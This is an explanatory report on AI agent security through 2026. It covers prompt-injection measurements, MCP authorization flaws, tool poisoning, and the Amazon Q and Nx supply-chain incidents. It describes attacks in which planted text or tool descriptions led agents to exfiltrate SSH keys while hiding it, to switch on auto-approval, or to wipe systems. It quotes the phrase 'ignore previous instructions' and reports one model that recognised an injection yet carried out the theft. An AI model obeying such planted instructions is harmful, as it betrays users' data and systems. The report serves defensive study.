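Adversarial training can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. A model can learn to stop working whenever data looks odd, which defeats the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished. With no attack present, Llama-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training and about 16% after learning to copy correct actions. PIPETTE's version of Qwen3-4B, trained with feedback on individual words rather than one score for the whole task, completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original.

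Large developers have also begun to reward variety. Google's automated testing for Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, according to *AutoPI* (2026), but Google has not published how many different techniques the testing covered. Without that number, a customer can learn little from a company's statement that it trained on thousands of successful attacks.

### Anthropic's measurements

VentureBeat compared what four companies had disclosed about prompt injection by spring 2026 and found that no two disclosures were alike. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave a single score on known attacks delivered through connections to outside services. Google gave no figure for Gemini 3. Meta measured its protective software on a public benchmark. Anthropic tested four uses, including browsing, and its figures looked the worst, partly because it tested against stronger attackers.

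The 31.5% figure that drew attention came from the card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026. By then, Anthropic's earlier browser test was no longer informative because the model's failure rate on it was close to zero. Anthropic hired professional attackers to find new attacks in more complex web pages, and selected 129 test environments it had kept out of the models' training. The attacker had ten attempts in each environment, and a program checked whether the harmful action had taken place. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 62.8% of the environments. With the safeguards Anthropic then used in its products, the figures were 0.5% and 3.9%. The November 2025 rate of 8.0% without safeguards came from an easier test, so the higher rate in May 2026 does not mean the newer model was weaker.

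In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 again reported results from 129 browser environments. This time the protected version used auto mode, which has two layers that an attack must get past. Probes, small detectors trained on the model's internal signals, scan incoming material for planted instructions. A separate classifier examines outgoing actions and blocks dangerous ones. The results below are for models that reason in writing before they act.

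| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The clearest improvement is in the unprotected models, where attackers succeeded against Opus 5 about a ninth as often as against Opus 4.8 on this test. General ability does not explain this difference, because Mythos 5 is a stronger model than Sonnet 5 and was about 30 times as easy to hijack. With auto mode, attackers already succeeded against Opus 4.8 in only one of 1,290 attempts, so Opus 5 had little room to improve.

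The result of 0 in 129 is impressive, but it comes from a test with auto mode on, and auto mode is optional. Without it, users of Claude Cowork, the Anthropic product used for the test, have only the probes, and Anthropic did not publish a browser result for Opus 5 with the probes alone. Under a strict definition, the protection behind the best figure is therefore not a default fix, because some users do not have it. VentureBeat also noted that companies building their own products on Opus 4.8 do not get Anthropic's safeguards with the model.

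Anthropic's red-teamers had developed the attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, before trying them on others, so they had not practised on Opus 5. The results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards are identical in the two cards, which suggests that the Opus 5 test reused the same attacks. In May, Anthropic had also held a one-week contest in which experts attacked its models directly for prizes, but the equivalent for Opus 5 was not ready when the card came out. The sample of 129 scenarios is also small. Even if similar attacks could break 2.3% of all scenarios, a test of 129 would record no successful attacks about one time in twenty.

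Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, built a benchmark for comparing developers' models, working with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several AI companies. People competed to hijack agents in 28 scenarios, and Gray Swan kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. The probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The lowest rate for another company's model was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%. Anthropic published these results, but the test conditions did not favour its Claude models, which ran without extra safeguards while the others ran as their makers offered them to the public, possibly with safeguards.

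### From 15 attempts to 1,000

A success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts can still leave a large risk, because attackers can try more often than that. Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success, p, regardless of how the others turn out. The chance that all 15 fail is then (1 − p)¹⁵. This chance was 98% on the benchmark, so p is 1 − 0.98^(1/15), or about 0.13%. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^(1000/15), or about 74%.

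Published measurements do not fit the assumption that attempts are independent. Anthropic's tests often report both the share of single attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which an attack eventually succeeds, so readers can compare the second figure with the share expected if attempts were independent. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. All five rows are for models without the additional safeguards of Anthropic's products.

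| Test | Success per attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer's screen | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 57.5% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 68% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, browsing | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |

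The measured rate is much lower every time because attacks succeed repeatedly in some scenarios and never in others, a difference that an average hides. In an extreme case, attacks might succeed on almost every attempt in 2 scenarios out of 100 and never in the other 98. The success rate would be 2% within 15 attempts and still 2% after 1,000. Repeating similar attacks adds less than the formula assumes, so 74% is probably too high for an attacker who keeps reusing the same set of attacks.

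An attacker who learns from failures can make later attempts better than earlier ones. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, at first found no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models in coding tasks. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version on older Claude models, and that version eventually broke 57.5% of the coding scenarios for Opus 4.8, although the model itself had not changed. For such an attacker, a figure derived from 15 attempts with ready-made attacks could be much too low.

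A safeguard can also lower the success rate of individual attack attempts without protecting more scenarios. When Opus 4.8 operated a computer through its screen, Anthropic's safeguards reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. That rise came from a single successful attempt in one of the 14 scenarios, so it is not evidence that the safeguards did harm. The results do suggest that the safeguards did little against an attacker who keeps trying.

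Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than reality, because a real attacker does not know the exact setup and risks detection with every attempt. That is fair for an attack on one chosen person, but text planted on a public web page reaches every agent that visits, and the attacker needs to hijack only some of them. The expected number of hijacked agents is the success rate per visit multiplied by the number of visits, whether or not the results are independent. In Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which would mean about two and 31 hijacked agents per thousand visits, respectively. These estimates assume an attack as good as the ones Gray Swan selected, and no further safeguards.

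### Attacks on real web pages

Few of the attacks researchers have found on real web pages are sophisticated. Google's researchers searched Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, for known injection phrases and used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false matches. According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, many of the texts they found were harmless. Some told visiting assistants to tweet like a bird, some were meant to keep AI systems away, and some told assistants to call a company the best in its field.

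A smaller group was malicious. Some pages contained instructions for the AI to collect passwords or internet addresses and email them to the attacker, and others tried to make it delete the user's files. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The researchers rated the attacks' sophistication as low and found few uses of the data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. They expected the attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

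*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of the same archive for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". A manual check of the matches confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, roughly one page in 124,000. Two services that scan internet-connected computers brought the total to 15,387.

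Few of these texts were attempts at theft. The largest group, 8,469 injections, was meant to make the AI produce useless output, such as random numbers. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text from automated copying, and 3,096 were tests to detect AI visitors, such as an instruction to include a certain word in a reply. About 1,500 promoted a product, a website or a person. Another 157 were meant to make the AI issue harmful commands, such as deleting a database. Only 13, on ten hosts, were meant to extract information, and nine of those targeted only the AI system's own instructions.

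The texts were also repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them. Half were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and browsers never display. Many seem aimed at programs that copy websites in bulk. A browser agent that works from the visible page or a screenshot would probably never read them.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether such texts work, in 5,200 trials with 13 models asked to summarise a page. Smaller models that received the page as plain text obeyed most often, at a rate of 8%. When the page kept its structure, so that the model could see which part was a heading, a comment or hidden data, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. A model that summarises a page can do much less damage than an agent with access to a mailbox, so these rates do not measure how often an agent would carry out a harmful action.

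The low number of serious attacks is mildly reassuring about the present, but both studies could find only certain kinds. They searched for known phrases, so they would miss an attack worded like ordinary company policy. The archive they searched also contains only public pages, not the emails, shared documents and pages behind a login where an agent does much of its most sensitive work.

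## The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools through an interface made for agents, whereas browser agents use websites made for people. An MCP server might search a customer database or send email, and any agent that supports the protocol can use it. Before MCP, each pairing of an agent and a tool might need its own connector.

OpenAI began supporting the protocol in March 2025, four months after Anthropic released it. In December 2025 Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic had co-founded with OpenAI, Google and others. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential servers by February 2026, about 15 months after the launch. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. By July 2026 developers were downloading the official MCP software kits more than 400 million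 times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

### What passes between agent and server

The user works in an AI application, such as a chat program or a code editor, which the protocol calls the host. For each MCP server, the host runs a client that handles the connection. A local server runs on the user's computer and exchanges text with the host through standard input and output (stdio), the basic channels programs on one machine use to pass data. A remote server runs elsewhere and serves many users over HTTP.

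The Model Context Protocol documentation illustrates the exchange with a weather tool. The client requests a list of the server's tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs. The host combines the tools from all connected servers into one list and gives it to the model. When the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model selects the weather tool and fills in the city. The client sends the request to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. The host adds the result to the model's input. If its tools later change, the server can notify the client, which fetches the list again.

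This exchange assumes trust in several places. Tool descriptions and results enter the same text as the user's request, so an attacker who writes either can attempt a prompt injection. A remote server without access control will run a tool for anyone who asks. A local server runs with the user's permissions, so installing one requires as much trust as installing any other software.

Anthropic knew about much of this at the start. It wrote in the launch architecture of the Model Context Protocol (2024) that servers "should be extremely easy to build" and that the host should keep them apart, so that no server could read the whole conversation or see into another server. It warned in the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) that tools can run arbitrary code, and told hosts to get the user's consent before using one. Anthropic thus gave the first public warning on the day of release,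 but it acknowledged that the protocol itself could not enforce these principles, so host and server developers had to act on the warning.

### How authorization arrived

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what they may do. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024), neither was part of the core protocol at launch, though clients and servers could arrange their own. This was reasonable for a local server, which normally only programs on the user's computer can reach, but much less reasonable for a remote server holding a company's customer records.

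The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added OAuth, the standard that many websites use to let one program act on a user's account in another without learning the password. OAuth was optional, and its rules applied only if a developer chose to have authorization. Suppose a programmer wants the agent in a code editor to read error reports from a monitoring service. The process runs roughly as follows:

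1. The editor contacts the service's MCP server, which refuses the request and points to its authorization server, the program that handles logins.
2. The editor obtains a client ID, which identifies it to the authorization server and is linked to a return address.
3. The editor invents a one-time secret and opens the login page in the programmer's browser. The link contains the client ID, the return address and a scrambled version of the secret.
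4. The programmer logs in and approves the editor's access.
5. The authorization server sends the browser to the return address with a short-lived code.
6. The editor sends back the code with the original secret. The authorization server checks the secret against the scrambled version and issues an access token, which the editor attaches to every later request.

The one-time secret protects the programmer if someone intercepts the code in the fifth step, because the code is useless without the secret. This technique is called PKCE.

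Most of the later trouble came from the second step. Ordinarily, a developer signs up by hand with each service and receives a client ID. MCP is meant to let any client connect to any server, and no developer can sign up in advance with tens of thousands of services. The March 2025 revision therefore recommended dynamic client registration, in which a program sends the authorization server its name and return address and immediately receives an ID, with no person checking the request.

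*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit open registration, with a real error-monitoring service as one example. The attacker registers a client whose return address is on the attacker's own site, then persuades a victim to click a login link containing the client's ID. The victim sees the service's genuine login page, signs in and approves access. The service sends the authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can then use the service as the victim.

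PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker started the process and knows the secret. Checking that the return address matches the registered one does not help either, because the attacker registered it.

The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol introduced a replacement, the client ID metadata document. The client's ID is now the web address of a small file, hosted for example on the editor's own site, that lists the client's name and permitted return addresses. The authorization server fetches the file and checks the login request against it. An attacker can still publish such a file, but only on a site they control, so the login page can show the user a domain name that the attacker could not simply invent.

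This helps only if the page shows the domain and the user reads it. It also does little against a malicious program already on the user's computer, because desktop clients often use a return address on that computer, and the login page cannot identify which local program is listening there.

The old method remained available alongside the new one. Clients were to use an ID arranged in advance if they had one, then a metadata document if the authorization server supported it, and dynamic registration as a fallback. This kept existing connections working, but an attacker can ignore the order of preference and use open registration on any service that still accepts it, even if every honest client has moved to the new method.

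In the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, the maintainers formally deprecated dynamic registration. It still works, but they advise developers against using it and plan to remove it. The protocol's list of changes includes a new policy that keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months, so removal cannot come before July 2027. Authorization as a whole remains optional, according to the protocol's *Authorization* (2026).

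| Revision | Authorization | Client registration |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Not part of the protocol | None |
| March 2025 | Optional, using OAuth | Dynamic registration recommended |
| June 2025 | Optional; a server must reject tokens issued for another server | Dynamic registration recommended |
| November 2025 | Optional | Metadata documents preferred, dynamic registration as a fallback |
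| July 2026 | Optional, with stricter checks on who issued a login code | Dynamic registration deprecated but still working |

The stricter check in July 2026 addresses a mix-up in which a malicious authorization server could trick a client that uses several such servers into handing over a code issued by an honest one. Clients must now compare the issuer's name, when the response includes it, with the one they recorded at the start. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) points out that none of the July changes is a new idea, since operators of OAuth systems have dealt with the same problems for years. As with web encryption, the remedy was available long before most people used it.

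The July revision also created a new opportunity for mistakes. It removed sessions, which had tied a series of requests together, so that any copy of a server can answer any request. A server that needs to keep information between requests now gives the model a handle, a piece of text to pass back with the next request. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that an attacker could use prompt injection to read or plant a handle. This is dangerous only if a server accepts the handle as proof of who is calling. Kale recommends that the server check the handle on every request, which each server's developer must remember to implement.

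### Scans of live servers

Zhou and colleagues made the most detailed study of how remote servers handle authentication in practice. They searched two catalogues of internet-connected machines, FOFA and Shodan, for signs of MCP and sent each of 28,715 candidates the protocol's opening message. They found 7,973 live remote servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without any authentication, 2,312 used a fixed key or token, and 2,428 used OAuth. When they checked 100 servers by hand, one was not a real MCP server.

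The 40.55% figure measures how many servers were open, but not how much sensitive data they exposed. The researchers examined a random selection of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer system, exposed by mistake. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

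The researchers then tested OAuth servers for nine kinds of flaw. Using only their own accounts, they logged in with VS Code's Copilot as the client, recorded its traffic and altered some of the requests. All 119 servers had at least one flaw. Client registration was flawed in 115 (96.6%), and 114 of those let an anonymous program register any return address. In 81 cases the authorization server accepted logins with the PKCE secret missing or unscrambled, and in 72 the approval page did not show where the authorization code would go. The researchers reported to the companies the flaws that had practical consequences, and obtained nine CVEs, seven of them for open registration.

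The 96.6% figure applies to a narrow group of OAuth servers, not to all of them. The researchers considered only the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, 46% of the total, because testing servers that require manual registration would have taken too much work. They then removed duplicates, broken servers and 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which were probably among the better protected. The result shows that developers who offer dynamic registration almost always leave it open. To exploit the flaw, an attacker would also need to get a victim to click a link and approve the request.

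A flaw in every server is not unusual for OAuth either. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers, few if any of them connected to AI, left at least one known threat unaddressed. The problem more specific to MCP is that the protocol's recommendation led developers to offer registration to strangers.

Some of the flaws came from servers that act as intermediaries between the agent and another service. Of the 119 servers, 81 did this, with one login between the agent and the MCP server and another between the server and the service, such as a project-management tool. Seven servers put the agent's return address in text that passed through the user's browser during the second login and did not check it when it came back, so an attacker could change the address and receive the authorization code. Twelve servers used PKCE for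 the first login but not for the second.

*MCP Servers on the Internet*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, covers more servers in less depth. By 28 April 2026, four days after it began collecting data, Censys had found 12,520 MCP services at 8,758 internet addresses, and by 6 May it had found more than 21,000 services. Its scanner requested each service's list of tools but never ran any of them. By matching tool names, Censys counted 1,056 services that offered access to databases and 687 that offered control of a computer system. About 90 services had tools with names such as "run_command" or "execute_command".

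The scan shows what strangers could see, but not whether they could use the tools listed. A server may show its tools to anyone and still require a password to run them, and Censys did not report what share of servers lacked authentication. A name like "run_command" also doesn't prove that the tool works. One server named "prod-corp-mcp-server" appeared to expose database settings and numerous access keys, but Censys concluded that it was probably a decoy for attackers.

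Censys also reported that 89.4% of the services used the March 2025 version of the protocol, which it mistakenly called the latest, and only 0.7% used the November 2025 version. These figures may exaggerate how outdated the servers were. A server that supports the version a client requests replies with that version, so if the scanner requested the March 2025 version, many newer servers would have replied with it too.

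Neither scan could find servers inside company networks. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) avoided this limit by collecting MCP servers from public repositories and using AI agents to build, run and repair them. Their collection, MCPZoo, has 64,611 different servers, and they could analyse more than 37,288 of these while the servers were running. But a server in a public repository may have no users.

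Existing security scanners flagged 96.89% of the MCPZoo servers as risky. In a manual check of a sample of the alerts, fewer than half were real, and different scanners often disagreed about the same servers, so headlines based on scanner output deserve little confidence. The study does not establish how many servers are dangerous, because one server can trigger several alerts and the share of false alerts therefore differs from the share of safe servers. If each alert had an independent 50% chance of being real, a server with three alerts would have an 87.5% chance of at least one real problem.

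### Servers that fetch any address

A common mistake in non-malicious MCP servers is to request a web address supplied by the agent without checking where it leads. The leaks through Bing and Teams in Microsoft 365 Copilot had the same cause. Anyone who can steer the agent, for example with text planted in a document, can make such a server contact systems inside the company's network that an outsider could not reach directly. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery.

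Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations had repaired the flaw by early October. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had reported all five cases. In versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, a specially written path could redirect the Toolbox's requests to internal or external machines. The flaw had a severity score of 8.0. Google added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and protection against DNS rebinding, in which a site's name points to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one afterwards.

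JPMorgan Chase had a documentation search server with two tools that fetched pages. One checked the address against a list of approved sites, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan's developers had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so they introduced the flaw while adding a feature. The other three fixes came from the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Mohiuddin said that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still had unresolved findings.

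In May, Mohiuddin had predicted that teams that shared no code or owner would make this mistake independently. The five cases support his prediction, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many servers he examined. The protocol does not tell developers to fetch unchecked addresses, but it makes the flaw easier to exploit because the caller is now a model that an outsider may be able to influence.

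Client ID metadata documents can introduce the same flaw, because an authorization server must fetch a file from an address that an unknown client supplies. The November 2025 revision warned that a malicious client could use this to reach private administration pages. The documents are therefore a safe remedy for open registration only if developers avoid the mistake that Google and JPMorgan made.

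### Tool poisoning

Authorization protects a server from unauthorized callers, but it doesn't protect a user who connects to a malicious server. Such a server can attack before the user has called any of its tools.

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack it called tool poisoning, which hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. Its example was a tool that adds two numbers. The description contained instructions to first read private files, including the user's key for logging in to other computers, to pass their contents along in an extra input called a side note, and not to mention this to the user. In the code editor Cursor, the agent read the files and sent them to the malicious server along with the numbers. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its approval window did not show the full input.

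The attack defeats the isolation that Anthropic described at launch. The malicious server never sees the conversation or the user's other servers, but the host puts every server's descriptions into one input for the model, and the model can use all the tools. A poisoned description from one server can therefore cause the model to misuse a tool from another. A server can also start with a harmless description and change it after the user has approved the server, since the protocol lets servers update their tools at any time.

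Developers often build agents with a framework, a ready-made package that connects a model to its tools. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) of the software company Dynatrace examined whether this software between the protocol and the model provides any protection. They tested 9,720 combinations of 18 models, 12 setups (11 frameworks and OpenAI's programming interface without a framework) and 45 attack scenarios. Each agent had a legitimate server with five working tools and a malicious server. A separate server recorded any stolen data that reached it.

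The attack succeeded in 2,113 combinations, which the researchers report as 22.9%, evidently leaving out combinations that gave no usable result. They defined success broadly. In 64.9% of the successes, the agent called the attacker's tool, but the researchers did not see it contact the attacker's address. In 23.0% it made contact, and in the remaining 12.1% the secret reached that address. Theft was therefore confirmed in about 256 combinations, or just under 3%. This is still a high rate for software that people leave running with access to their files.

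None of the frameworks had a deliberate defence. Attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time against nine of them, a difference small enough to be chance. Two others did better by accident. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, can't load two tools with the same name, which blocks attacks that imitate a legitimate tool, and AG2, at 4.6%, limits how tools can run.

The choice of model mattered far more, with attack success rates of 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro and 0.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 8 times out of 530, and its refusals often cited the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the text as a prompt injection and then carried out the theft anyway, so reassuring written reasoning doesn't guarantee that an agent will act safely.

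One remedy is to check tool descriptions before the model sees them. The researchers' scanner, which looked for suspicious patterns, caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly rejected 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. It could not catch every attack, partly because some arrive in a tool's results rather than its description. A host could also show users the full description and ask for approval again whenever it changes, though many users would approve text they had not read.

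The researchers sent four vendors five reports about the lack of protection, and the vendors rejected all five. By late 2026, about two years after MCP's release and 19 months after the Invariant Labs demonstration, users of these frameworks had no default fix for tool poisoning, so their protection depended on which model they had chosen.

### The Postmark package

Companies use Postmark to send automated emails, such as receipts and password resets. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that a package called postmark-mcp was stealing its users' mail. A developer with no connection to Postmark had published it on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, under a name that made it look official. The package let an agent send email through the user's Postmark account, and it worked properly for 15 versions. The next version added one line of code that secretly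 copied every message to the developer's own address.

The model called the tool to send an email, the tool sent it, and the result looked normal. The same messages would have been stolen even if the model had ignored every planted instruction. OAuth would not have helped either, because the user had intentionally given the package permission to send mail. Checking the tool's description would not have revealed the attack, because the harmful line was in the code.

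This was a real theft rather than a demonstration, although its extent is uncertain. Koi estimated about 1,500 downloads a week and perhaps 300 affected organisations, but a download does not show that anyone used the package to send mail. The developer removed the package from npm, but it remained on computers where it was already installed. Users had to delete it themselves and change any password or access key that had passed through their email.

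Malicious updates to trusted packages were a familiar problem long before MCP. Careful companies install a fixed version and review each update before accepting it, which would have kept out the harmful line if a reviewer had noticed it. But many published instructions for installing MCP servers have the host fetch the newest version each time it starts, so a harmful update can reach users without any action by them.

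### The dispute over starting local servers

A host starts a local server by running a command. The user or an installer adds a program's name and arguments to a configuration file, and the host runs that program with the user's permissions. The protocol does not require the program to be an MCP server. Anyone who can write to that file can therefore make the host run any program, which can do harm even if it never responds as a server should.

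In April 2026 the security company OX Security argued that this was a design flaw in MCP itself. According to Kale, OX estimated that as many as 200,000 servers were at risk. Shaikh and Montaruli credit OX with identifying 14 CVEs across the MCP ecosystem, some of which let an attacker run code remotely through the stdio mechanism. OX wanted a fix in the protocol. Developers build their products on the same official software kits, so a restriction there would protect all of them without relying on each developer to notice the danger and write their own checks.

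Anthropic replied that the configuration is trusted input. In its view, the feature is meant to run the command in that file, and a person who writes an entry has already decided to run the program, much as if they had typed the command. By this reasoning, a developer who lets strangers write entries has made a mistake in their own product and should check the input there.

A protocol-level restriction would also have broken working software. Developers distribute local servers as Python scripts, JavaScript packages, containers and compiled programs, and each kind starts with a different command. If the kits accepted only commands on an approved list, they would reject the custom servers that many companies write for their own use. The list would also protect less than it seems to, because it would have to include general-purpose launchers such as Python and npm's package runner, which run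 whatever code their arguments specify. A stricter design, in which the host starts only servers that someone has registered and signed, would protect users better. But it would require an authority to approve servers and would end the ease of building them, which Anthropic had made a principle at launch.

The strength of Anthropic's argument depends on who can write the configuration. The argument is strong on a personal laptop, because an attacker who can change the user's files can usually run programs without MCP. It is weak for a web product that lets customers add servers through a form, because a customer's entry becomes a command on the company's machine, and a developer who thinks of it as just a setting may not realise this. It is also weak when the agent itself can edit files, since planted text could make the agent write the entry.

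OX's figure of 200,000 does not settle the matter, because it is an upper estimate of exposed servers, not a count of those that strangers could configure. The CVEs are better evidence for OX's position, since they show that developers did let untrusted input reach the command. As a compromise, the kits could still support arbitrary commands but, by default, refuse any that arrive over a network unless the developer explicitly allows them. Local servers would start as before, and developers of web products would have to opt in.

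## AI coding assistants

Many of the programs that start local MCP servers are coding assistants, AI agents that write and run software for a developer. Some, such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, work inside a code editor. Others, such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI, run in a terminal, the window where developers type commands. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that Wiz, a cloud security company, had found AI extensions for code editors in at least 80% of the organisations it examined.

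A coding assistant has to read a project's files, change them and run commands to test the result, usually with the developer's own permissions. The developer's computer holds source code and often passwords, tokens for publishing software and login keys for servers, all of which the assistant can usually read. The assistant also reads text written by strangers and can send data out, so it has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. As with browser agents, blocking a few routes for stolen data achieves little, because a command line offers so many others. Command-line access also lets an attacker delete files or install programs.

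### Instructions inside a project

Developers often copy other people's repositories, which are project folders with their history of changes. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, list the places in a repository where an attacker can leave instructions, including code comments, documentation and bug reports. The most direct is a rules file, a text file of instructions for assistants working on the project, such as which style to follow. Some assistants load this file automatically as trusted configuration. If it contains an order to download and run a program, a developer can set off the attack by opening the project and asking the assistant for help.

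Greshake and colleagues warned in February 2023 that text in a code library could reach code-completion tools. Those tools only suggested code, and a person decided whether to use it. Maloyan and Namiot say that assistants that act by themselves first appeared in 2024.

Coding assistants' main safeguard is to ask the developer before running a command, but attackers have found ways around it. In one attack, text in a bug report caused GitHub Copilot to edit a settings file in the project, switch on automatic approval, and then run commands without asking. Microsoft patched this in August 2025 by requiring the user to turn the setting on. In October, Amazon Web Services acknowledged in a notice, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), that these two coding assistants could run some commands without confirmation after reading a malicious file. The file could hide its instructions in invisible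 characters.

In June 2026 AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed another flaw in Amazon Q, which could automatically run commands from a malicious project's configuration files. The developer first had to tell the editor to trust the project, but people routinely do that to start work.

### The Amazon Q release

The two best-documented incidents of 2025 began with stolen or misused access to a software project, and the attackers then turned to the AI tools. On 13 July 2025, someone added a file to the public code of Amazon Q's extension for VS Code, a widely used editor. The file started Amazon Q with every tool approved in advance and gave it an instruction in English. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the instruction was to return the computer to a near-factory state, and it also covered the user's resources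 in Amazon's cloud.

Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses the project's public records to date each step of the attack. Twenty minutes after adding the instruction, the attacker changed the packaging script to fetch it only when Amazon built the version for customers, so tests would not show it. The change sat in the public code for four days. Amazon released it in version 1.84.0 at 20:29 UTC on 17 July and replaced that version at 03:58 UTC on 19 July. The bad release was current for about 31 and a half hours, which Fortune (2025) rounds to two days.

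Amazon's first statement credited security researchers with reporting the problem, according to SC Media. Three people reviewed the change that removed the malicious code. Zenity Labs found that this was unusual for the project, so Amazon's developers probably knew by the evening of 18 July that something was wrong. The public learned of the malicious code from 404 Media on 23 July, four days after a safe version became available.

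AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traced the break-in to an access token in the build system that had broader permissions than it needed. Amazon replaced the credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0 and issued a CVE. It found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running on any customer's computer. The hacker told 404 Media that the error was deliberate and that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater". Zenity Labs could not confirm the hacker's claim of gaining access through a contribution in late June, because the public archive shows no activity on the project by the hacker's account that month.

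The attacker could have written an ordinary command to delete files. One advantage of using the assistant instead was that a reviewer would have seen only a call to Amazon's own product and a paragraph of English.

### The Nx packages

Nx is a tool for building large software projects, installed from npm about six million times a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published versions of it that stole secrets from developers' computers. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* gives the Nx team's account of how the attackers did it.

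Outsiders propose changes to a project through pull requests. An automatic check inserted the title of each pull request into a command without treating it as plain text, the same kind of mistake that allows SQL injection. An attacker wrote commands in a title, and they ran with permission to change the repository. The attacker used that permission to alter a script and start the project's publishing process, which sent out the project's npm publishing token.

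According to *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025), the Nx team had already removed the faulty check from the main version of the code, but an older branch probably still contained it. A default setting also contributed. In February 2023, GitHub made read-only access the default for such automatic processes, but only in new repositories, and Nx's repository was older.

The first malicious version appeared at 22:32 UTC. A member of the Nx community reported the problem on GitHub two hours later, and npm removed the main package's malicious versions at 02:44, a little over four hours after the first one appeared. Kurmi's figure of 5 hours and 20 minutes counts the time until Nx's owner revoked the compromised account. Some people were affected without choosing to install Nx, because its VS Code extension fetched the latest version to check the version number.

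The harm lasted much longer than the malicious packages stayed online. The malware posted what it stole in public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* counted more than 1,700 users with exposed secrets. GitHub hid those repositories on the morning of 27 August, but almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked a day later. Attackers then used stolen tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public, and they were still publishing a victim's code on 31 August.

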